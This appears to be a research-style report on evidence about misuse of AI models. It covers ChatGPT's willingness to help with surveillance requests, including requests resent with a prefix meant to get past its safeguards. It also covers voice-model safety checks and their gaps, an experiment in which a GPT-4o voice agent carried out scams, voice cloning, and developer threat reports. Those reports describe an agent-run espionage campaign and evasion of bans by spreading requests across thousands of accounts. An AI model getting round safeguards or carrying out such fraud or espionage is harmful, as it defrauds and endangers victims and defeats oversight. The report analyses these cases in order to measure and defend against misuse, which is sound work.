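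The experiment used 110 requests, half in plain language and half written to get round the model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 per cent. One person scored every answer and counted it as help only if it went beyond general remarks. Two AI models scored the same answers and agreed with the human scorer 85 to 96 per cent of the time, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the result.

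The sample was small and unrepresentative. There is no complete list of surveillance requests to sample from, and Hussain developed the 55 plain requests by trying early versions on ChatGPT, to show what kinds of answer it could produce. Even if they had been a random sample of all surveillance requests, chance alone would leave a range of about 47 to 72 per cent for the share ChatGPT helps with. The results for particular topics rest on even fewer cases. ChatGPT helped with six of seven plain requests about surveillance infrastructure and four of eleven about disinformation and censorship. Hussain tried each plain request once, and ChatGPT helped with 33. Hussain then sent the other 22 again with a short added prefix meant to get past the safeguards, and ChatGPT helped with 8 of them. The plain requests also asked for a reply of one paragraph or a piece of code, which limited how much detail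 an answer could contain.

Many of the requests also have lawful uses. A transport authority might ask how to cover a station with cameras, and a model cannot distinguish that request from the same one sent by somebody who wants to follow a person through the station.

More importantly, Hussain did not compare ChatGPT with a web search. Much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, as Hussain accepts, though a chatbot can gather it in one place and adapt it to the user's situation. The share of requests answered does not measure uplift, which here means whether the chatbot makes surveillance easier, because a model may answer readily but only repeat the first page of search results. A model that refuses nearly every request for help with a weapon might still make a large difference to the few people it answers.

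The distinction between willingness and uplift also applies to the biology trials. Hong and colleagues turned the classifiers off, so their results provide little evidence about willingness. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which is evidence of willingness. The study also measured uplift, finding a fourfold increase in accuracy. A developer would need both kinds of evidence to estimate the risk from a public model.

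### Has anyone compared the channels?

None of these studies varied the access channel. Zhang and colleagues gave participants one tool connected to several models, and Hackenburg and colleagues built their own chat page. Hussain notes that a model's safety filtering may differ between the website and the API but tested only the website. The results therefore cannot show whether closing one channel, or checking its users more carefully, would prevent more harm than taking the same step with another channel.

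A suitable experiment would use a harmless task that resembles misuse, such as finding flaws planted in test software. Researchers would randomly assign novices to five groups. One would have only the internet. Two would use the same model under identical safeguards, one through an app and the other through the API, with an AI agent available to write any scripts. The last two would use the model through the app and the API respectively, each with its usual safeguards.

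The difference between the app and API groups under identical safeguards would show the effect of the channel itself. If that difference changed under the normal safeguards, the change would come from how the developer filters each channel. The researchers could record both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded to tell whether the API made people more skilled or only let them try more often. The invented example of 10 API users and 200 app users depended on that distinction.

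An experiment comparing access channels would need a task easier than making a virus, so that enough people succeed for a difference between channels to be detectable. If 5 per cent of people succeeded through one channel and 10 per cent through another, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 2,200 across five groups. If the rates were 30 and 50 per cent, about 93 people in each group would be enough.

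Comparing text with voice needs a different design, because speech changes the pace as well as the medium. At a typical speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say. Hackenburg and colleagues found that slower and shorter replies removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, so a spoken model might lose much of that advantage. But people might also trust a voice more than text. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the same model persuade one group by normal text, a second by speech, and a third by text that appears at speaking pace. Comparing the last two groups would measure the effect of the voice itself.

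## Voice interfaces

Developers build speech systems in two quite different ways, so an experiment comparing speech with text would have to specify which kind it used.

### Two ways to build a talking model

The older design for voice interfaces uses three models in sequence: one turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a third reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Each model has to wait for the one before it, so the user hears a pause. The language model also receives only the words. If a tenant who has just had an eviction notice says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, the text is the same as if she had said it cheerfully.

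The newer design uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, which replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. Such a model can respond to tone and pace as well as words.

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used this design but still had to take turns. A small program called a turn detector estimated when the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the detector cut the user off if it triggered too early and made the reply feel slow if it triggered too late.

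GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It chooses many times a second whether to talk, keep listening or interrupt. It passes harder questions to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

### What a transcript leaves out

Developers already have classifiers for text, so the easiest way to screen speech is to transcribe it first. In systems that pass speech through a transcription model and then a language model, the classifier can read the same transcript as the language model, including any errors. If a single model processes the audio directly, the classifier reads a transcript produced separately. The model may then interpret a request correctly even though the transcript is wrong.

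Continuous conversation makes transcription harder. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still require separate messages, so a server has to divide overlapping speech into turns. Uberti and Malkani explain that the newest message stays provisional, and that its wording, timing and even its speaker can change as more audio arrives. Checking the provisional text risks acting on a mistake, but waiting for the final text delays the check while the user keeps listening. If the model speaks at 150 words a minute, the user hears five words during a two-second check.

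GPT-4o's safety training carried over well from text to clearly spoken requests. OpenAI converted its written tests into synthetic speech and scored the wording of the replies. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95 per cent of the text tests and 93 per cent of the audio ones. It also behaved consistently across 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries. However, the synthetic speech had no background noise such as traffic, and OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that safety behaviour weakened with poor audio and interruptions. Both are likely when people call from a car or over a bad telephone line.

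OpenAI added tests for GPT-Live based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Live generally matched or outperformed Advanced Voice Mode. The main exception was emotional reliance, where the larger GPT-Live model scored 0.82 and its predecessor scored 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose cases that the older models had handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use.

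Other risks depend on the sound of a voice. A user could play a recording of a stranger and ask the model to identify the speaker or guess their religion. A text classifier can process the question but cannot tell whose voice is in the recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, and the share of voice-identification requests it correctly refused rose from 83 to 98 per cent.

Outside testing found that these refusals were inconsistent. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o two versions of a task that asks whether the same person is speaking in two clips. The model tended to refuse one version and answer the other, and the researchers suspected that this was because the instructions were different.

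### Whom voice brings in

Voice could bring in telephone callers, drivers and people who find reading or typing hard. A smart speaker in a kitchen also lets a whole household use one account, so the developer may know who owns the account but not who is talking.

Translation could further extend the reach of voice interfaces. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a speech model, released in May 2026, that understands more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. A customer could therefore call a company's support line and speak a language that none of its staff understand, but the system might not be able to reply in that language.

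Businesses also put voice models on phone lines that people already call. Yelp, the American review site, uses GPT-Live to answer calls to restaurants about reservations and food orders, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Some callers may be talking to a model for the first time. If the restaurant's system handles only bookings and orders, however, they cannot use it as a general assistant, for example to explain a rental contract.

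It is much less clear how many of these people are new to AI models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week used features such as voice and dictation, and it later gave a combined figure of 250 million. It also said that ChatGPT as a whole had gained 200 million users in the two months before the later figure. The two periods may not match exactly. On these numbers, newcomers alone could explain the rise in voice use only if about half of them spoke or dictated, compared with about 15 per cent of users in July. Existing users probably account for much of the increase, especially as OpenAI had just improved the product, but Kantrowitz's interview, the source of the later figure, does not give separate numbers for new and existing users.

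Better evidence would come from asking new users whether they had used a chatbot before and whether they could have typed the same request. A developer could also measure how many telephone callers later open an account, though this would miss callers who can only reach the model by telephone.

### Harmful requests made aloud

People often use "AI voice scam" to mean asking a voice assistant for harmful help, building a system that telephones victims, or copying a particular person's voice. A fraudster can combine these, but a measure that stops one may do nothing about the others.

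Asking a voice assistant for harmful help works much as it does in text. Speech probably adds little for a skilled abuser, because computer code and long instructions are hard to use when spoken. The people most likely to gain are those who could not easily have typed the request, but nobody seems to have measured how many there are. OpenAI notes that GPT-Live cannot run code itself and that when it passes work to another model, that model's safeguards apply. Automated monitors can also end a call when they detect a potentially harmful conversation about biology or chemistry.

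### Automated callers

When an API customer uses a model to make fraudulent calls, the person talking to the model is the victim. The victim asks for nothing harmful, so a classifier that checks only the victim's side of the call will not detect the fraud. Signs of fraud are more likely to appear in the customer's instructions to the model or in what the model tells the victim.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI voice agent could carry out the steps of a fraud. They connected GPT-4o's voice to a web browser and tried five kinds of scam five times each, with a researcher playing a victim who believed the caller. An attempt counted as a success only if it achieved its goal on a real website or app, such as moving money out of a bank account.

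| Type of scam | Success rate | Actions | Call time | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 40% | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Stolen email login | 60% | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stolen social media login | 40% | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Bank transfer | 20% | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Fake tax official demanding a gift card | 20% | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

Nine of the 25 attempts succeeded, or 36 per cent. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent. Many of the failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password, and others from the bank's complicated website.

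The costs in the table, which average about 65 cents, cover only successful calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones of the same type, the 25 attempts cost about $16, or $1.80 per success, which is still very little for a fraud that can empty a bank account.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge as a major limitation that they tested whether the caller could carry out the steps of a scam, but not whether it could persuade a victim. A real victim may hang up, ask questions or call the bank, so the 36 per cent success rate applies only once a victim has decided to cooperate. The experiment also did not measure how often OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have stopped the caller.

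The number of calls needed for each successful fraud depends on how many people cooperate. In a hypothetical campaign where one call in 2,000 reaches somebody who will cooperate, and the agent then succeeds 36 per cent of the time, it needs about 5,600 calls for each success. If only one call in 20,000 reaches such a person, it needs about 56,000. Each success then costs ten times as much and gives the developer, the telephone company and the people called ten times as many chances to notice the campaign.

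OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o provide some evidence on spoken persuasion, though about politics rather than money. OpenAI reported that, among more than 3,800 participants, conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person, and that the effect had almost vanished a week later. Two years after those tests, models were more persuasive than human persuaders in text. Newer voice models may also be more persuasive than GPT-4o was, so its results are not a reliable guide to current models.

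The cost and the engineering work have both fallen since 2024. GPT-Live became available through the API in September 2026 and supports telephone calls. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the voice layer, so a three-minute call costs 15 cents before telephone charges and the cost of any other model. OpenAI claims that GPT-Live understands letters and numbers well; misunderstanding them caused several of the 2024 failures. Legitimate support lines need these improvements too.

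Customers can pair the voice with GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model. If they use another company's model, OpenAI handles the conversation but may not see the reasoning or actions behind it, while the other company may not hear the call. Fraud could be harder to recognise when each company has only part of the record.

OpenAI's rules prohibit spam and deception, and its customers must tell people that they are talking to AI unless that is obvious. OpenAI also runs classifiers during live API sessions and can halt a conversation. But a bank's real fraud alert and a scammer's fake one may use almost the same words. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know whether the API customer really works for the bank.

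### Cloned voices

Voice cloning makes new speech that sounds like a particular person, and it does not require a conversation or a frontier language model. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in the United States received a recorded call in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) recounts that a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Tighter controls on ChatGPT's voice mode would not have prevented the call.

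Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers and tested 604 listeners in two experiments. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for clips of two different people with similar voices.

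The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They recognised 61 per cent of the clones but mistook 33 per cent of the real voices for AI. If one telephone call in 1,000 used a clone and people judged calls this accurately, they would raise about 540 false alarms for every clone they caught.

Fake voices could be easier or harder to detect in a real scam than under these conditions. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a mother may recognise her own son better than a stranger would. The clips also averaged only about five seconds, and listeners judged longer ones more accurately. But the listeners judging whether clips were real knew that some were not, whereas a mother answering the telephone has had no such warning and may be frightened.

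Later studies give little reason to think that people can quickly learn to tell cloned voices from real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that clones did not seem more human than real voices overall, but listeners tended to label clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech without making their judgements more accurate. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number is a safer defence because it does not depend on how the voice sounds.

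Frontier developers are also adding voice cloning to their own products. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets customers clone a voice from a recording of up to 120 seconds and use it in live conversation through its API. OpenAI limits a similar feature to eligible customers and asks for two recordings, one with a sample of the voice and one in which the speaker reads a set phrase giving consent. How well this protects people depends on how reliably OpenAI checks that both recordings come from the same real person.

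### What the fraud figures count

It is hard to tell from official figures how much fraud any of these products causes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Those complaints accounted for 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

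The AI total combines voices with fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos, as HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The closest available figure for voice-cloning losses covers "distress scams", in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. PPC Land puts these losses at just over $5 million, less than 1 per cent of the AI total. Total losses from voice cloning may be higher, because cloned voices may also be used in investment and business fraud.

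The figures also depend on what victims notice and report. The FBI accepts that the AI total may be too low, and the listening studies suggest this is because people who cannot recognise a clone will not mention AI in a complaint. Some may also blame AI for a call from a good human impersonator. Even a perfect count of cloned voices would not show which company's software made them, or whether a model or a person conducted the conversation.

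### Controls on the model's voice

The main safeguard against impersonation is to give the model a fixed set of voices. OpenAI made GPT-4o's preset voices with actors and trained the model to use them. In rare cases during testing, the model still imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI added a classifier that checks the model's speech as it is generated and ends the conversation if the voice does not match the preset.

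In internal tests, this classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96 per cent of its alarms in English were correct. OpenAI warned that the classifier might cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages. False alarms would probably also make up a larger share of all alarms in everyday use, because the model rarely changes voice there, while the tests were full of deliberate examples.

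GPT-Live continues this approach with nine predefined voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating real people. When OpenAI detects potentially unsafe speech during a call, it can steer the model to a safer answer, play a spoken warning, show support resources as text or end the call. Testers found that the model followed the rules on cloning and impersonation even without these system-level checks. OpenAI published accuracy figures for GPT-4o's voice classifier but no comparable figures for GPT-Live.

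At the end of July 2026, OpenAI also began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark, to supported GPT-Live audio. OpenAI's public verification tool can detect the watermark in a saved file. This could help an investigator or journalist who has a recording, but a person on a phone call has no file to check. The watermark cannot help identify audio from ElevenLabs or any other company that does not use OpenAI's system, so a recording without the watermark could still be fake.

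### Keeping recordings

A developer needs the original audio to check its transcripts, investigate a cloned voice or find out why a classifier failed. But a recording reveals more than a typed message, and may include the speaker's accent, signs of illness and the voices of other people in the room.

Companies have different policies on keeping users' audio and training on it, even for similar features. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* help page explains that ChatGPT keeps dictated audio for as long as the user keeps the chat. It deletes the audio within 30 days after the chat is deleted, with some exceptions, including for security. Anthropic deletes dictated audio once it has converted it to text, and does not train its models on users' voices. The French developer Mistral may train on voice messages from its consumer plans unless the user opts out.

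OpenAI keeps audio from voice conversations for 30 days, according to *How to Save and Transcribe Your ChatGPT Voice Conversations* by Sonix, a transcription company. DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers voice chat using OpenAI's models, promises that neither it nor OpenAI keeps a recording after the session ends. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that neither company can listen to a disturbing answer that a user reports the next day.

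A company that promises not to train on audio may still store it. When OpenAI opened its telephone line in 2024, many observers assumed that it wanted recordings of different accents and background noise to train on. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was not training on calls or transcripts, but that statement did not cover how long OpenAI would keep the calls.

Bystanders have even less control, because they never accepted the terms. If our tenant asks about her notice period on speakerphone while her flatmate is talking to a doctor, the model may receive both conversations. ChatGPT's record mode, which transcribes meetings, can distinguish several speakers. OpenAI deletes the audio immediately after transcription, according to its *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, but the transcript, which can include what bystanders said, remains under rules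 the employer sets.

As a compromise, providers could delete most audio quickly and keep only the calls that a classifier flags or a user reports. Reviewers could then examine suspected abuse without the provider storing everyone's conversations. They would still lose the calls the classifier missed, which they most need to improve it. A small random sample of recordings from users who agreed to share them would help, although fraudsters would be unlikely to volunteer. Users also cannot agree on behalf of other people in the room.

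Recognising banned users by voice might stop a fraudster from returning under a new name, but the developer would have to compare every caller with stored voice profiles. This is a form of voice identification, which OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when users ask for it.

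## Misuse that developers have reported

When developers ban accounts for misuse, they sometimes describe what the users were doing in public threat reports. OpenAI began issuing these in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including state espionage and fake dating apps.

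One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse happens through a particular channel. But because developers choose which cases to report, even a large number of cases cannot show how often it happens.

### Espionage with a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it has seen abusing AI). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to try to break into about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some attempts succeeded.

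The agent did much of the work that a team of hackers would normally do. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), describes how it explored the victims' networks and decided what to examine next without waiting for instructions. The Hacker News described the campaign as an attack "without major human intervention", which is a fair description of the labour, but people still set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data.

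Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic also added classifiers to recognise similar activity.

Guru and colleagues used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and the median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the group would have been hard to pick out by its number of techniques. It stood out because it had the agent join those techniques into one continuous operation.

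MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a group likely linked to China. Its entry gives the same number of targets and the same sectors as Anthropic's account. The listing shows that MITRE found the account credible enough to include, but it is not a second investigation.

The group's use of Claude Code also does not establish which access channel it used, because customers can use the tool with a monthly subscription or through an API account.

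### A fake think tank run from ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The operators of one group, which OpenAI traced to Russia, ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and hired local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees did not know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts or who was ultimately behind them.

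The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fake material was a minority of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

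Outsiders can check part of this account. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of public reach, partly because politicians had responded. That is the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted.

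Other claims in the operators' reports were false. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents that they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed. A developer can read what its users wrote, but users' accounts of their own success are unreliable when they are trying to impress their bosses.

The operators' paperwork also exposed them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that using AI to save work had helped get the operators caught. OpenAI shared information about the operation with the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

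The second group of accounts came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Real outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, which anyone can read. One persona's social media account displayed its location as Iran. The operators also produced batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement.

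A case from Anthropic's report shows that an operation can produce a lot of text and still have little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and linked them to hundreds of fake social media accounts. Few real readers responded, and Anthropic rated the operation 2 on the same scale. The Russian operators wrote far less with AI but reached more people because they got schools, journalists and politicians to pass their story on.

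### Attacks that run on other people's API keys

Anyone who holds a copy of an API key can use it. Criminals collect keys that companies have left exposed or steal them during break-ins. According to Anthropic, brokers sell these keys to unauthorised resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when its allowance runs out. Criminals can also use a stolen key to run an attack at the owner's expense. In either case, the activity appears to come from the owner.

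In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, including European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions, and also combined stolen databases into a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

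The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners. Stricter identity checks would not have helped much, because the owners were genuine customers. Revoking the keys would have cut off the owners too.

In another case, people Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A third group broke into a company that sells AI services, took its keys for several developers' models, and then tried similar methods on about 30 other AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude but never got it. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems and nobody broke into its own.

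Buyers of cheap access can also become victims. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the activist, and it does not name the victims. Withholding the names protects the victims, but outsiders can check little beyond the internet addresses and domains that Anthropic published.

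### Thousands of accounts used to copy a model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

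The September report names those three and adds Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic gives enough detail about four of the campaigns to estimate how much each account was used:

| Developer accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
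|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 771,000 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout, but operators often use some accounts heavily and then move to others. Even so, six or thirteen requests a day is what an ordinary person might send. An operator who spreads requests over thousands of accounts can avoid the burst of requests from a single account that would make API abuse easy to spot.

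Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and for requests that resemble attempts to extract training data. It blocks the requests, bans the accounts and can require customers it suspects to verify their identity. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. Some of those requests contained passwords and company secrets. The customers probably did not know that another developer was receiving their data.

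Whether copying a model counts as misuse, as this report uses the term, depends on the method. Opening accounts with stolen cards is plainly fraud. Training on another model's answers breaks Anthropic's terms, but Fortune (2026) noted disagreement about which copying is illicit and which is standard industry practice. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations.

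Other developers have described similar behaviour. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. These reports make it more likely that copying is widespread, but they do not confirm the number of accounts Anthropic attributes to each company.

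### Does the channel predict the misuse?

The published cases do not fit well with the automated, high-volume misuse one might expect on APIs, and they fit even less well with the small-scale fraud one might expect on apps. The table lists the four cases alongside three others from Anthropic's report.

| Case | Channel | What gave it away | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Claude Code | Suspicious activity on Anthropic's service | Anthropic banned the accounts and told victims and agencies |
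| Russian fake think tank | ChatGPT accounts | Reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT, according to Linvill | OpenAI banned the accounts and informed the authorities |
| Activist in Europe | Stolen API keys | Anthropic gives no first signal | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Copying of Claude | Fraudulent accounts, mostly behind resellers | Links between accounts and patterns in requests | Anthropic blocked requests, banned accounts and required identity checks |
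| Dating apps with AI personas | API access through resellers | Often signs of account abuse, not the conversations | Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI laboratories |
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station | A Claude account | A tip from outside investigators | Anthropic removed the account and built new detections |
| Research on making a virus more harmful | A research platform, resellers and later consumer subscriptions | A classifier blocked a grant application | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned |

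Copying a model takes millions of answers, so software has to send the requests. Anthropic does not break down its totals by channel, but some of its countermeasures apply specifically to API accounts, which supports the idea that the largest volumes pass through programmable access.

Guru and colleagues offer the only direct comparison of channels. They scored each of the 832 banned accounts for risk from 0 to 100 and found no statistically significant difference between accounts that used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools. About 80 per cent of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code.

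The result is more surprising because part of the score depends on the interface, and the API and coding tools receive the most points, so chat users should have scored lower, other things being equal. But the groups were small, so the comparison may have missed a real difference. The people who used only chat or only the API must be among the 20 per cent who did not misuse Claude Code, or about 166 accounts at most.

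People's requests to the model were more informative than the channel they used. Of the 832 people, the 54 who used the model to move between computers inside a network they had broken into scored about 10 points higher than the rest. Most of the others sought help with preparation, such as writing malicious software, which 560 of the 832 did.

Fraud also extends beyond apps. The dating network's operator, a Chinese app studio, used Claude to exchange about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, or roughly 94 messages per person. Users had been promised real people but were chatting with more than 4,700 invented personas. The studio also hired people for the video calls that Claude could not make. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a classifier that examined a single exchange could not detect the deception.

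Criminals have also run large frauds through ChatGPT accounts. People working shifts in an office can defraud many victims this way without an API key. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported on a network in the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran romance, investment and fake police scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams in which fraudsters used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and read more like a native speaker's.

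These reports include no very small frauds, such as one person writing a few fake rental adverts. Such frauds may well be concentrated on apps, which have the most users and the fewest requirements for access, but nobody can tell from the reported cases because developers selected them for being large or unusual.

Many operators also use several channels at once. The virus research involved a platform that served dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a service that did not store its requests, while its developers worked through resellers and fake accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The ban might only have moved the activity to another channel.

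Operators also use models from several developers. The dating network used one model for conversation, another to suggest replies to its human workers and a third for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each developer sees only the stage that runs on its own model, unless other developers share what they know.

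### The cases that reports leave out

Developers can only report misuse they know about. Anthropic learned of the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. In another case, over many sessions, Claude helped a Chinese state security office prepare briefings on dissidents, and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic eventually found that operation, but it may have missed others like it.

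Different detection rates can make one channel look more dangerous than another. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an app and 1,000 misuse an API. If the developer catches 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, it will ban 100 app users and 400 API users. A reader who saw only the bans would conclude that misuse was four times as common on the API.

The same problem affects trends. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of their study, which ran from March 2025 to March 2026. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but also conclude that a growing number of people use AI for cyberattacks. Their data cannot show this, because they chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of bans for having enough detail to analyse.

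Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That choice is sensible for a report meant to warn other companies, but it makes the cases a poor sample for estimating how common each kind of misuse is.

Developers rarely report banned accounts as a share of all accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised copying, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Readers cannot calculate a rate from this figure without the total number of accounts on the same products.

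Anthropic came closer to a systematic count in its work on biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both peaceful and harmful purposes. Because the search included harmless projects, it gives a better idea of how much of the activity was concerning than the five cases Anthropic described at length. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in those five cases intended harm, so the cases may not count as misuse in this report.

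The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the damage. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that built surveillance tools. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in one year. The Chinese campaigns involved hundreds of times as many accounts, but the harm from copying a model can't be compared with the harm from tracking dissidents by counting accounts.

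### What outsiders can check

Only the developer has the account records and conversations behind a threat report. Outsiders can check the report only against traces the operation left elsewhere, such as published articles, web domains and infected computers. An influence operation is therefore easier to check than an espionage campaign whose victims remain anonymous.

For some of Anthropic's reports, outside investigators had evidence that did not come from Claude's records. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel wifi to reach its targets, and Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the Central African radio station and independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

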